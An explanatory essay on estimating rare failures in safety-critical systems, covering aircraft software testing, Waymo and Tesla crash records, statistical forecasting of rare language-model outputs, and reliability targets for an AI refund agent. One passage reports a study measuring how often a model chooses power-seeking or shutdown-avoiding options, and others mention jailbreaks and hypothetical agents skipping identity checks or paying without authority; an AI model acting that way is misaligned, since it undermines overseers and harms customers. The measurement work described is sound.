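Engineers had this problem with aircraft software long before language models existed. A common requirement for civil aircraft was less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli calculated how long testers would wait to see one failure in a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. The average wait is more than a million years with one copy running, and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

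Testing faster than real time helps only with systems that seldom act. If a program handled one input a month and testers could run each input in a tenth of a second, testing would take 16 days. A flight-control program handles ten or more inputs a second, so testers have almost no idle time to skip.

Butler and Finelli also examined a popular shortcut, in which separate teams write three versions of a program and the system follows the majority. If the versions fail independently, each once in a million runs, at least two will fail on the same run about three times in a trillion runs. But Knight and Leveson had tested 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than independence would predict. To prove that joint failures are rare enough, testers would have to run the versions together for as long as they would have tested a single system.

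Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion using Bayesian statistics, which treats probability as a degree of belief that evidence updates. For an observer who knows nothing about a system except that it has run for t₀ hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the system has an even chance of running another 1,000 hours without one and a 9% chance of running another 10,000. Fixing faults as they appear improves reliability less and less, because testers tend to find the faults that cause the most failures first. In one project, total testing time was 22 times the estimated mean time to failure after the 40th failure, and 70 times after the 130th. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so testers need another long run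 without failures before they can trust the repaired system.

Other engineers later cited the 1993 paper as if it had set a fixed numerical limit. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, wrote that it had not, and that the limit depends on the system and the available evidence. They added that cheap computers had by then made enormous simulated tests possible, but engineers still had to trust the test equipment and the grader.

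Few AI products promise anything close to one failure in a billion hours, and a well-funded company can run 30,000 good tests. The old limits on testing matter more for rare failures that do serious harm. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) points out that even a one-in-a-billion failure can happen many times if a billion people are running agents continuously.

### How far would a driverless car have to drive?

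*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, applies the same reasoning to driverless cars. US roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Dividing 3 by that rate gives about 275 million miles. Driverless cars would have to cover that distance without a death to show with 95% confidence that they were at least as safe as human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to do so.

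| What the test would show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than for human drivers, if no failures occur | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The true rate to within 20%, if it equals the human rate | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate lower than for human drivers, if the cars are 20% safer (80% chance of success) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

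The 275 million miles is a minimum. A car exactly as safe as a human driver would average three deaths over that distance, so it would nearly always fail the test. Google's cars had driven only about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode by the end of 2015, though driverless fleets have covered far more since.

### Ways to manage with fewer tests

The rule of three leaves out what the tester knew beforehand. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) imagined an assessor who is 90% confident, before any road tests, that a car is 100 times safer than a human driver. That confidence might come from a simple backup system that engineers have verified. To be cautious, they assume that if the car is not that safe, it is only just worse than a human driver, which is the hardest case to rule out.

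The assessor starts at 90% confidence (odds of 9 to 1) and needs 69 million clean miles, instead of 275 million, to reach 95% (19 to 1). An assessor who starts at only 10% confidence (1 to 9) needs 476 million. By the same formula, a 99.9% claim for a chatbot would take about 750 clean trials starting from 90% confidence and 5,200 starting from 10%.

The argument then depends on whether the 90% is justified. Littlewood and Strigini had calculated that if all n of a developer's previous products met their goal, and nothing else is known, the chance that the next one will is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Eight successes would therefore justify 90%. But the developer would first have to show that all eight were 100 times safer than a human driver, which is even harder than proving the original claim.

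Zhao and colleagues also calculated how many more miles a car needs to drive after a software update. Suppose the old version has driven its 69 million clean miles. If the assessor is 99% sure that the new version is no less safe, the car needs about 19 million more miles. If the assessor is only 80% sure, it needs about 170 million, which is more than the first version needed.

Testers can also pick hard cases on purpose and correct for having done so, a method called importance sampling:

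estimated failure rate = average of [F(x) × P(x) / Q(x)]

Here F(x) is 1 if case x fails and 0 if it succeeds, P(x) is how often the case occurs in live use, and Q(x) is how often it occurs in the test. A failure on a case that is 100 times as common in the test as in live use therefore counts for a hundredth as much.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) applies the method to a model's answers. The researchers made an unsafe version of a model, sampled its answers to a prompt, and reweighted them by how likely the original model was to write them. With 500 samples, they could estimate rates of harmful answers of about one in 10,000. At that rate, an ordinary sample of 500 answers would contain no harmful ones 95% of the time.

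Importance sampling works badly if the unsafe version rarely produces a kind of failure that the original model does produce. The sample may then miss that failure, or include it with a weight large enough to distort the estimate. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sampled only from the original model, repeatedly moving their effort to half-written answers that seemed likely to end in failure.

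An operator can get the probabilities of a language model's answers from the model itself, but has to estimate P(x), the probability that a customer sends request x, including how common each hard case is. If all the failures come from one kind of request and the operator's estimate of its frequency is five times too low, the estimated failure rate will also be five times too low.

Testers can also count a more common event in place of the one they care about. In *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, a reply to the RAND report posted on an engineering mailing list, Bishop (2016) suggested counting crashes instead of deaths, since driverless cars would still have seat belts and airbags. Bishop read the required distance off RAND's graph as about a million miles, though RAND's table gives 1.6 million. Either distance is practical for a test fleet, but the argument depends on driverless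 crashes being as deadly as human ones. If driverless cars crashed half as often as human drivers but each crash was three times as deadly, they would pass a test that counts crashes and still cause 50% more deaths.

### Forecasting rare behaviour from a small test

The rule of three treats all clean results alike, although some may have been near misses. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) measures how close each query came by its elicitation probability, which is the chance that the model's answer to it will show the unwanted behaviour. For example, a model that refuses a query once may still give a harmful answer to it one time in 1,000.

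The forecast is based on the riskiest queries in the test. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics concerned with record highs, says that under fairly general conditions the top end of a large sample follows one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assumed one of these, the Gumbel. They converted each elicitation probability p into a score,

score = −log(−log p)

Under the Gumbel pattern, the share of queries above a given score falls exponentially as the score rises, which appears as a straight line on a logarithmic scale. The researchers fitted this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extended it to the number of queries expected in deployment.

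As a result, each tenfold increase in queries multiplies log p by the same fraction. In this invented example, the fraction is three-quarters.

| Number of queries | log₁₀ p for the riskiest query | p |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −4 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | −3 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | −2.25 | 0.56% |
| 100,000 | −1.69 | 2.1% |

A developer who tested 1,000 queries would have measured the first two rows and forecast the others.

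For the main experiments, a model wrote 100,000 queries asking how to make each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Jones and colleagues used tests of 100 to 1,000 queries to make forecasts for much larger sets, which had 10,000 to 90,000 queries when the forecast was about the riskiest query. To save computing time, they mostly measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence or keyword. The table converts their average errors into factors and compares them with those of a simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores.

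| Forecast | Average error, Gumbel method | Average error, simpler method |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation probability of the riskiest query | Factor of 50 | Factor of 250 |
| Share of queries above a risk threshold | Factor of 6 to 7 | Factor of 2,000 to 11,000 |
| Chance of at least one harmful output (tests of 1,000) | Factor of 20 | Factor of 300 |

An error by a factor of 50 is less serious than it looks, because the probabilities were mostly tiny. Forecasts for the riskiest query were off by less than two percentage points on average, and 72% of them were within a factor of ten. The Gumbel method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method. This advantage is important because a forecast that is too low could lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

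In a test closer to real use, the researchers also sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, and the average error for the riskiest query fell to a factor of about 1.5. In another experiment, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown, under different system prompts. The forecasts were off by five percentage points on average, but by 14 points in the cases that matter most, where no test prompt had made the model more likely than not to choose the bad option.

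These models date from 2024, and no forecast went beyond about 1,000 times the size of the test, whereas large services handle billions of queries. Sampling many answers to every query also takes a lot of computation. Jones and colleagues suggested importance sampling as a remedy, and the 2026 methods have since reduced the computation needed for such estimates.

The method's most limiting assumption is that test and live queries come from the same distribution. This was true in the experiments because the researchers drew both sets from the same pool. They did not study what happens when the distribution changes, but they warn that attackers may adapt to a model and users may find new uses for it.

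### Sampling error and shift

The gap between a measured failure rate and the live one has two parts:

live rate − measured rate = (live rate − test rate) + (test rate − measured rate)

The test rate is the rate the tester would find with unlimited cases from the same source. Running more tests shrinks the sampling error (the last bracket) but not the effect of distribution shift (the bracket before it). *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) warns that distribution shift from jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards, can make catastrophic failures much more common.

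Suppose 2% of a chatbot's live requests are about a new product that the test leaves out, and the chatbot gets 10% of those wrong. Those errors add 0.2 percentage points to the live failure rate, no matter how long the test was.

| Clean tests | Upper limit on the test rate | Upper limit on the live rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.298% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 0.210% |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 0.200% |

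At ten million requests a day, a 0.2% failure rate means 20,000 failures a day. Three million clean tests would not have revealed any of them, but 30 questions about the new product would have had a 96% chance of exposing the problem.

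## What does the record of driverless cars show?

An operator that counts failures in live use doesn't have to guess which cases its customers will bring. The best public record of such failures is for driverless cars. In the United States, companies must report their crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, and Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, also publishes its mileage.

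### Why disengagement reports misled

The oldest public figures are for disengagements, not crashes. A disengagement occurs when a safety driver takes control because of a technology failure or another concern. California's Department of Motor Vehicles has required companies to report them since 2014. The latest reports cover more than 9 million test miles from December 2024 to November 2025.

The distance cars travel between disengagements is a poor way to rank companies, because each company chooses where it drives and when its drivers take over. Suppose two companies run identical software. One tests in a quiet suburb and tells its drivers to wait until a crash looks likely. The other tests downtown and tells its drivers to take over whenever they feel uneasy. If the first reports a disengagement every 50,000 miles and the second every 2,000, the first looks 25 times better, though it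 takes more risk with other people's safety. The count also leaves out dangerous manoeuvres in which the driver didn't take over.

Even comparing a company with its own past is difficult. Pan and colleagues reanalysed 479 disengagements in California between December 2017 and November 2019, dividing each company's count by the miles it drove.

| Company | Disengagements | Per 1,000 miles | Change in rate per month | 95% interval for the change |
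|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 0.083 | −2% | −5% to +1% |
| Cruise | 154 | 0.120 | −7% | −9% to −5% |
| Pony AI | 43 | 0.225 | −14% | −20% to −6% |
| Zoox | 58 | 0.593 | +1% | −4% to +5% |

Waymo had the most disengagements but the lowest rate per mile, because it drove by far the most miles. Zoox had about a quarter as many disengagements as Waymo, but its rate was seven times as high.

Waymo's disengagement rate seemed to be falling by about 2% a month, or 38% over the two years. The simplest model for such counts, the Poisson, assumes that disengagements happen independently, in which case the variance of the monthly counts should equal their average. The variance of Waymo's counts was 2.03 times their average, so Pan and colleagues multiplied the standard error (the typical size of the chance error) by the square root of 2.03, which raised it from 1.1 to 1.6 percentage points a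 month. The evidence for an improvement had been borderline before this correction, and afterwards the data were consistent with anything from a 70% fall over the two years to a 27% rise.

The correction allows for the extra variation but doesn't explain it. Changes in routes or cars, or a few bad months, could have caused the variation. Cruise and Pony AI still showed an improvement after the same correction, but a company can also improve its results by sending its cars to easier streets.

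### Waymo's crashes compared with human drivers'

Crashes are a better measure than driver takeovers, since a company can decide when a driver should take over but not whether a crash happened. Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The counts below are calculated from the differences and percentages it publishes. The intervals are approximate and don't include uncertainty in the human crash rate.

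| Crashes involving | Waymo | Human drivers over the same distance | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| An airbag going off in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| A serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |

Figures for single cities can be much weaker evidence. Waymo lists a 100% reduction in serious-injury crashes in Atlanta, where its cars had none in 8.6 million miles. Human drivers would average about two over that distance and would have a 15% chance of having none.

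The result depends heavily on the human baseline. Waymo bases its own on police-reported crashes involving passenger vehicles in the counties where it operates, leaving out freeways and giving more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. The baseline for human drivers is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. If Waymo had judged its San Francisco cars by the Phoenix baseline, their 90% reduction in injury crashes would have been 66%.

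Waymo also raises the human injury rate to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that are not reported to the police. Without that adjustment, the overall reduction would be smaller, at about 74%. The human baseline isn't matched to Waymo's driving by time of day, and it includes drunk and distracted drivers. It therefore represents the driving that Waymo's cars might replace, which is a lower standard than a sober, attentive person driving a new car.

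Waymo's own researchers developed the method and published it in peer-reviewed papers, including *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues. The company lets anyone download the data.

The best outside check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by insurers. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and finds 68% fewer crashes of the kind people would normally report to police. The reduction in injury crashes was 81%, almost the same as Waymo's own figure.

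The results for all police-reportable crashes varied more by city. Waymo's rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% higher, though the sample there was small. Waymo's 90% figure for San Francisco is compatible with the 35% because it covers injury crashes and runs to 2026. But someone who hears only that Waymo is "90% safer" there would probably not guess that its advantage in all reportable crashes had been so much smaller.

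The institute's analysis was independent, but its data came from the companies. Its researchers had to decide which crashes a reasonable person would have reported, and they kept only 22% of the 736 public-road crashes in which the automation was engaged. If they had counted 50% more crashes for Waymo, the 68% would have dropped to 52%. The institute criticised the federal reporting system for not requiring companies to report their mileage. For example, it found ten police-reportable crashes involving Zoox but could not calculate a crash rate.

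### Tesla and the missing miles

Tesla also announces mileage, but not in a form that allows the same comparison. In July 2026 it said its robotaxis had driven more than 380,000 miles without supervision and with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). On Waymo's Austin baseline, an average human driver would have a 29% chance of driving that far without an injury crash. Tesla's claim also covers only "notable" incidents. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a critical analysis of NHTSA's records, counts three driverless Tesla crashes a month from May to July.

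Tesla made a stronger claim in October, when it announced no injuries in 3.11 million driverless miles, according to AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed*. The Austin baseline would predict ten injury crashes over that distance. However, Motorhead counts 24 driverless crashes in nearly 2 million miles up to September, one of which put somebody in hospital. The two sources may define a driverless mile or an injury differently, but the public figures don't show whether they do.

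Even a rate of one injury crash in 2 million miles would be well below the baseline. But Tesla runs its driverless cars only on low-speed streets and in parking lots, where a human driver would also seldom hurt anyone. Across all 43 robotaxi crashes in NHTSA's file, including those with a safety monitor on board, the median speed just before the crash was 1 mph.

The opposite mistake is to count every scrape against Tesla. Fortune (2026) quotes an estimate by the news site Electrek that its robotaxis had crashed once every 57,000 miles, nearly four times as often as human drivers. That count included a car backing into a pole or tree at 1 mph, which few people would report. If only 22% of the crashes were reportable, as in the institute's sample, the rate would be one in about 260,000 miles. (Most of those early miles also had a safety monitor on board, who may have prevented other crashes.)

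It also isn't always clear who was driving. According to Motorhead, a remote operator was steering the car in five of the 43 crashes, but Tesla reported that its automated system was engaged. Motorhead found no such case in more than 2,700 reports from Waymo and Zoox.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco and turned off its traffic lights. More than 1,500 Waymo cars stalled at intersections or in traffic lanes, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. At least three cars got in the way of emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation.

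Waymo's cars are designed to treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops, and they crossed more than 7,000 that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). But the cars sometimes sent requests for remote staff to confirm that it was safe to go. Waymo had adopted this precaution when its fleet was small, and it had worked in smaller outages. This time the requests arrived faster than staff could answer them.

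Waymo has not disclosed how many staff it had to answer its cars' requests for help, but a hypothetical case shows how quickly a queue can form. Suppose 25 people each answer one request a minute, or 1,500 an hour together. If 1,000 cars each ask for help once every ten hours, staff get 100 requests an hour and most of the staff are idle. If a power cut makes every car ask twice an hour, they get 2,000 requests an hour. After one hour, 500 requests are waiting and a new request has a 20-minute wait. After three hours, the wait is an hour. Each waiting car can also block others, which may then need help too.

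A test of one car at one dark intersection would have missed this, because the car would have asked for help and got it within seconds. Waymo's crash rate misses it as well, since it would include a crash into a stalled car but not a delayed ambulance.

Waymo paused the service during the outage. It then supplied its cars with information about power cuts so that they would hesitate less at dark intersections, gave its emergency hotline staff more training and introduced a system for handling urgent problems first. At a city hearing in March 2026, it would not say how many remote staff it had for each car, or when it would have enough capacity to respond faster. Without those figures, outsiders cannot calculate whether the queue would form again. *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2025) quotes two autonomous-vehicle experts, Philip Koopman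 and Missy Cummings, who want operators to need further permits once their fleets pass a certain size. That seems reasonable, since the number of cars was part of the problem.

### The school buses

The second failure began with a Waymo software release dated 20 August 2025, which changed how its cars predicted what other road users would do. The cars were already designed not to obstruct priority vehicles, including buses, and this had caused no known trouble. US drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has its stop arm out. After the update, a Waymo car that had stopped for one could determine that it was in the bus's way and drive on, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

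Most of Waymo's fleet got the release in mid-September, and the first known case followed on 22 September. Media reports prompted NHTSA to open an inquiry on 17 October. Waymo's engineers found the cause that month and installed a fix between 5 and 17 November. In December the company recalled 3,067 vehicles, all of which had the fault. By then Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions.

Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo believed its software fix had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses. But Education Week (2026) reports that Austin's school district had documented 23 violations by January, some of them after the recall.

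At least one of the later cases had a different cause. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped correctly and asked remote staff whether it was facing a school bus with active signals. An employee in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out, according to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by federal accident investigators. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. A simulation of the corrected software would have shown the car stopping, but not the employee's mistake.

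On 9 November 2026 NHTSA began to examine whether the recall had worked, because most of the violations had happened after the correction. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports Waymo's reply that it had received no citations since March. That is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays. To support its claim to be better than human drivers, Waymo would need to give its violations per stopped school bus rather than per mile, since a car can drive for days without meeting one.

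### When every car has the same fault

Waymo's cars share software and remote staff, so one fault can affect all of them, whereas human drivers seldom make the same mistake at the same moment for the same reason. Similarly, a failure at a shared supplier can take down two chatbots at once.

Suppose a city has 3,000 driverless cars, and each has a 0.1% chance of stalling on any given day. If the cars stall independently, about three will stall each day, and tow trucks can deal with them. If a shared fault stalls them all together, the average is still three a day, but all 3,000 stall on about one day in 1,000 and none stall on the other days. Each car is equally reliable in both cases, but with the shared fault there is a 48% chance that a two-year record would contain no stalls at all.

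Shared faults also make the usual Poisson intervals too narrow, though the effect is probably small for Waymo's existing crash record. If its injury crashes varied twice as much as expected under a Poisson model, as its disengagements did, the interval for the reduction would widen only from 79–85% to 78–86%. Such adjustments can't account for a shared fault that has not yet appeared.

### How far a good crash rate reaches

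Waymo's record is strong evidence that its cars have injured fewer people than human drivers would have over the same miles on the surface streets of these five cities. Waymo says it has not yet driven far enough for a statistical comparison of deaths. The record also doesn't cover driving in snow, which these cities rarely get.

It also excludes freeways, where Waymo had too few miles to compare. In November 2026 California banned Waymo's cars from the state's freeways after several had entered construction zones. Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* reports that the state called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then stopped using freeways across the country. It had recalled its cars for a similar problem earlier in the year and resumed freeway service in the summer.

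The new recall, over closed freeway lanes, lists eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, none with a collision or injury, according to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*. A passenger who chose a freeway trip in October because of the 82% reduction was relying on a figure from different roads. A second recall, filed the same day, concerned a car that stopped for a police officer's hand signal, lost sight of the officer and rolled forward into a collision. Waymo had finished correcting that fault by 6 November, but it still had no remedy for the closed-lane problem when The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* appeared later that month.

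The software is the hardest condition to hold fixed. Waymo pools the miles from all its releases, which gives a more precise average but can hide a bad release. Suppose a new release doubled the rate of injury crashes for 15 million miles before engineers withdrew it. It would cause about ten extra crashes, and the overall reduction would fall from 82% to 81%. Waymo still has to test each release before installing it, because the live record can include the new software's crashes only after the public has been exposed to them.

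## How should an operator define reliability for a live system?

Waymo can publish a crash rate because people largely agree on what a crash is and the cars record their own mileage. Most operators of AI agents have neither advantage. Rabanser and colleagues argue that the classical definition of reliability does not yet transfer to agents in general, because requests are open-ended, conditions keep changing and people have not agreed on what counts as a failure. Pan and colleagues think engineers can start now by writing out each part of the reliability claim for one system before giving it more autonomy. Rabanser and colleagues' objection is strong for a general assistant but much weaker for an agent with one job and a few tools, because the operator can decide most of these questions, including what counts as a failure.

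Suppose an online shop has an agent that handles 30,000 refund requests a month and can pay refunds itself. The shop reports 99.9% uptime for the agent. If traffic is steady, about 30 customers a month get no reply, and the figure doesn't measure what happened to the other 29,970.

### Deciding what counts as a failure

The shop first writes down the agent's job, which is to decide each request correctly under the current policy and pay what is due, or to pass the case to staff with the facts they need. The shop then sorts the possible failures by severity.

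| Severity | Examples |
|---|---|
| Minor | A slow reply; the customer has to ask twice |
| Moderate | Refusing a refund that is due; paying the wrong amount; misstating the policy |
| Severe | Paying without authority; skipping the identity check; revealing another customer's details |

Wrongly refusing a refund is the easiest failure to overlook, because it saves the shop money and many customers won't complain. Misstating the policy is also a failure, even if the agent pays nothing. Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling, and the airline then refused to pay. It argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, but in 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected that defence and ordered the airline to pay damages.

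For severe failures, it is better to count broken rules than harm done. Rabanser and colleagues imagine an airline agent that must check a caller's identity but skips the check because the caller volunteers a booking reference. The caller is the real account holder, so no harm results. They still count the skipped check as a violation, since anyone who guessed a reference could get in the same way.

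### Where the claim applies and what it counts

The shop could keep the earlier operating envelope for a refund chatbot (orders under 90 days old, in English, under the current policy) and add a limit of $500 per refund. The envelope should also include ordinary faults, such as a payment system that times out, and attempts to trick the agent into paying, because a system that hands out money will attract them. The agent should detect cases that fall outside the envelope and pass them on.

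An operator can meet almost any reliability target by narrowing the range of cases it covers, so the claim needs to state what share of live cases that is. If the target covers 60% of live cases, 97% accuracy on those guarantees a correct result in only about 58% of all cases.

The unit of exposure also changes the result. Suppose the agent wrongly refuses a customer twice and pays on the third attempt. That is one success in three conversations, or one success in one case if the shop looks only at how the case ended. A stricter rule is to treat everything a customer writes about one order as a single case and count it as failed if any decision in it was wrong. Payment errors need a separate rate, measured against the number of refunds paid. If the agent pays 12,000 refunds a month and six are unauthorised, that is 0.02% of cases but 0.05% of refunds.

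A monthly average can hide a bad week or a badly served group. An average accuracy of 97% could come from three weeks at 99% and one at 91%, or from 99% for most customers and 60% for the one in 20 who paid with a gift card. The shop should therefore publish the figures for its worst week and worst-served group beside the average.

When many groups are compared, the lowest score will be partly due to luck. With 20 groups and 100 checked cases from each, the worst group would typically score about 93% even if the true rate were 97% in every group. The shop can limit this by naming a few groups in advance and checking more cases from any group that falls short.

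### Setting the targets

Because a justified handover to staff counts as a success, the shop also needs a cap on handovers. It can calculate the agent's accuracy on the cases it finishes, and always publish that figure alongside the share of cases it finishes. If the agent tells a customer "I can't help with that" and doesn't pass the case to anyone, the shop counts that as a failure.

In this example the agent finishes 24,000 cases a month and hands over 6,000.

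| What the shop measures | Target | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Response: a reply within 30 seconds | 99.9% of messages each month | Server logs for every message |
| Correct resolution, among cases the agent finishes | 97% over the month; 94% in the worst week and in every named group | Staff check 2,000 random cases a month, plus extra cases from small groups |
| Unauthorised action | At most 1 in 10,000 refunds over a year; none above $500 | Automatic check of every refund, plus the staff sample |
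| Recovery: errors put right within two working days | 90% of errors | Errors found in the staff sample |
| Handover to staff | At most 25% of cases | Staff mark whether each handover was necessary |

Each target also needs a rule about sampling error. If staff check 2,000 cases and find 40 wrong, the measured accuracy is 98%, with a 95% confidence interval of 97.3% to 98.6%. The whole interval is above the 97% target, so the shop can say it has met it. If they check 200 cases and find 4 wrong, the accuracy is again 98%, but the interval runs from 95% to 99.5%, so the true accuracy could be below the target.

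Recovery is the easiest target to measure badly. If the shop counts only the errors that customers report, it misses those nobody noticed. A random sample includes both kinds. If staff check the cases and find that 30 of the 40 errors had already been corrected, the recovery rate is 75%, well short of the target.

The payment system itself should reject any refund over $500, so that the limit doesn't depend on the agent following it. This applies Pan and colleagues' recommendation to use permission checks that an agent cannot waive.

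Finally, the shop lists the changes that would invalidate the claim, such as a new model, new instructions, a new payment tool or a new returns policy. It should also set an expiry date, because customers can change even if the software stays the same. An agent that rewrites its own settings from experience is harder to cover with such a claim. Pan and colleagues suggest treating every update the agent keeps as a new version, with independent tests and a comparison of failures before and after the update.

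### Error budgets for wrong answers

An error budget is the number of failures that a target allows. Teams that run online services often release new features freely while some of the budget is left, then concentrate on repairs once they have used it up. The shop's 97% target allows 720 wrong cases a month out of the 24,000 the agent finishes.

The shop can count failed requests almost exactly from its server logs, but it has to estimate wrong answers from its sample. With 40 errors in 2,000 checked cases, the best estimate is 480 wrong answers for the month, with a 95% interval from about 340 to 650. The shop is probably within its budget, but it could have anywhere from about 70 to 380 errors left.

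Staff also get the count late. Suppose a faulty update makes the agent wrong in 12% of the 800 cases it finishes each day. That is 96 errors a day, enough to use up the month's error budget in seven and a half days. If staff wait two days before checking a case so that they can measure recovery, the agent will have made about 190 errors before anyone sees the first one. The shop would do better to check part of the sample on the same day.

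A team with 200 wrong answers left in its error budget might reasonably release an update that could cause 50 more. It should not treat unauthorised refunds the same way. The first should lead to an investigation, even if the yearly target allows a dozen more.

### One score or several?

Rabanser and colleagues advise operators to look at the separate measures of reliability that matter for their own use. A brainstorming tool that produced the same ideas every time, for example, would score high for consistency but be poor at its job. They also calculate an overall score, the plain average of an agent's scores for consistency, predictability and robustness. An agent that scores 0.9 for consistency, 0.9 for predictability and 0.6 for robustness has the same average as one that scores 0.8 on all three, but the first may go wrong whenever a customer phrases a request unusually. A single score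 is convenient for ranking ten products or comparing this month with the last. For the shop, it is good enough to draw up a shortlist, but not to decide whether an agent should handle payments.

They score safety separately to avoid hiding a rare disaster, but that score is itself an average over severity:

safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average severity)

A low-severity violation counts as 0.25 and a high-severity one as 1. An agent that commits a low-severity violation in 4% of tasks therefore scores 0.99, the same as an agent that commits a high-severity violation in 1% of tasks, so the shop would need to see the two kinds of violation separately.

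Even if an operator puts a price on each failure, the average cost can hide the risk of a rare, large loss. Suppose one agent overpays 120 refunds a month by $20 each, which costs $2,400. Another never overpays, but each month it has a 1% chance of a fault that pays out $240,000. Its average cost is also $2,400 a month, but it has an 89% chance of going a full year without a loss. After such a year, the shop could easily conclude that the second agent was free of errors. A daily cap on total refunds, enforced by the payment system, would protect the shop far better than a more precise average.

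### Stricter targets for more autonomy

Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability requirements should rise with an agent's autonomy. In their view, an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant but is unacceptable when it works alone, because nobody checks its output before it takes effect.

A simple formula shows how much stricter the requirement should be:

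errors that reach customers = agent's error rate × (1 − share that reviewers catch)

If the agent drafts replies with a 3% error rate and staff catch 80% of the errors, 0.6% of replies reach customers with an error. To meet the same standard without review, the agent would need to be right 99.4% of the time. The shop has to measure how many errors staff catch, because people who see one bad draft in 33 may stop reading carefully. If they catch only 30% of the errors, 2.1% of replies reach customers with an error.

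The shop could therefore increase the agent's autonomy in stages. The agent would first draft replies for staff, then pay refunds of up to $50, and pay up to $500 only after it had met the targets at the lower limit. Pan and colleagues similarly recommend blocking irreversible actions until the controls have been shown to work in live use.

### What strict targets cost

The easiest way to make an agent more accurate is to have it hand over more cases to staff. The invented figures below assume that it hands over the cases it is least sure about and that staff spend six minutes on each.

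| Share handed over | Wrong cases among those it finishes | Staff time per month |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,350 of 27,000 (5%) | 300 hours |
| 20% | 480 of 24,000 (2%) | 600 hours |
| 40% | 180 of 18,000 (1%) | 1,200 hours |

Going from 10% to 20% prevents 870 errors for 300 extra hours of work, or about 21 minutes per error. Going from 20% to 40% prevents only 300 more, at two hours each. If staff get 1% of the extra 6,000 cases wrong, the net reduction falls to 240 errors, and the work rises to two and a half hours per error.

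Customers also wait longer for a person than for the agent, and thousands of them would be waiting for an answer that the agent would have got right. Staff may fall behind when an unusual event lowers the agent's confidence in many cases at once, as Waymo's remote staff did during the power cut. If the agent's confidence predicts its errors poorly, the shop pays for extra handovers that add little accuracy.

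A strict target is still worth the money for severe failures, but two hours of staff time could easily cost more than a small overpayment.

### What the law asks of a published figure

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that advertise figures they can't support. Workado sold a tool for detecting AI-written text and advertised it as 98.3% accurate. According to the FTC's complaint, *In the Matter of Workado, LLC* (2025), students in Norway had built the underlying model for an undergraduate thesis and trained it on research abstracts. The 98.3% came from tests on academic text. Workado promoted the tool mainly for marketing copy and other everyday writing, but never tested it on such writing. The students had published results for non-academic text, on which the model's best accuracy was 74.5%.

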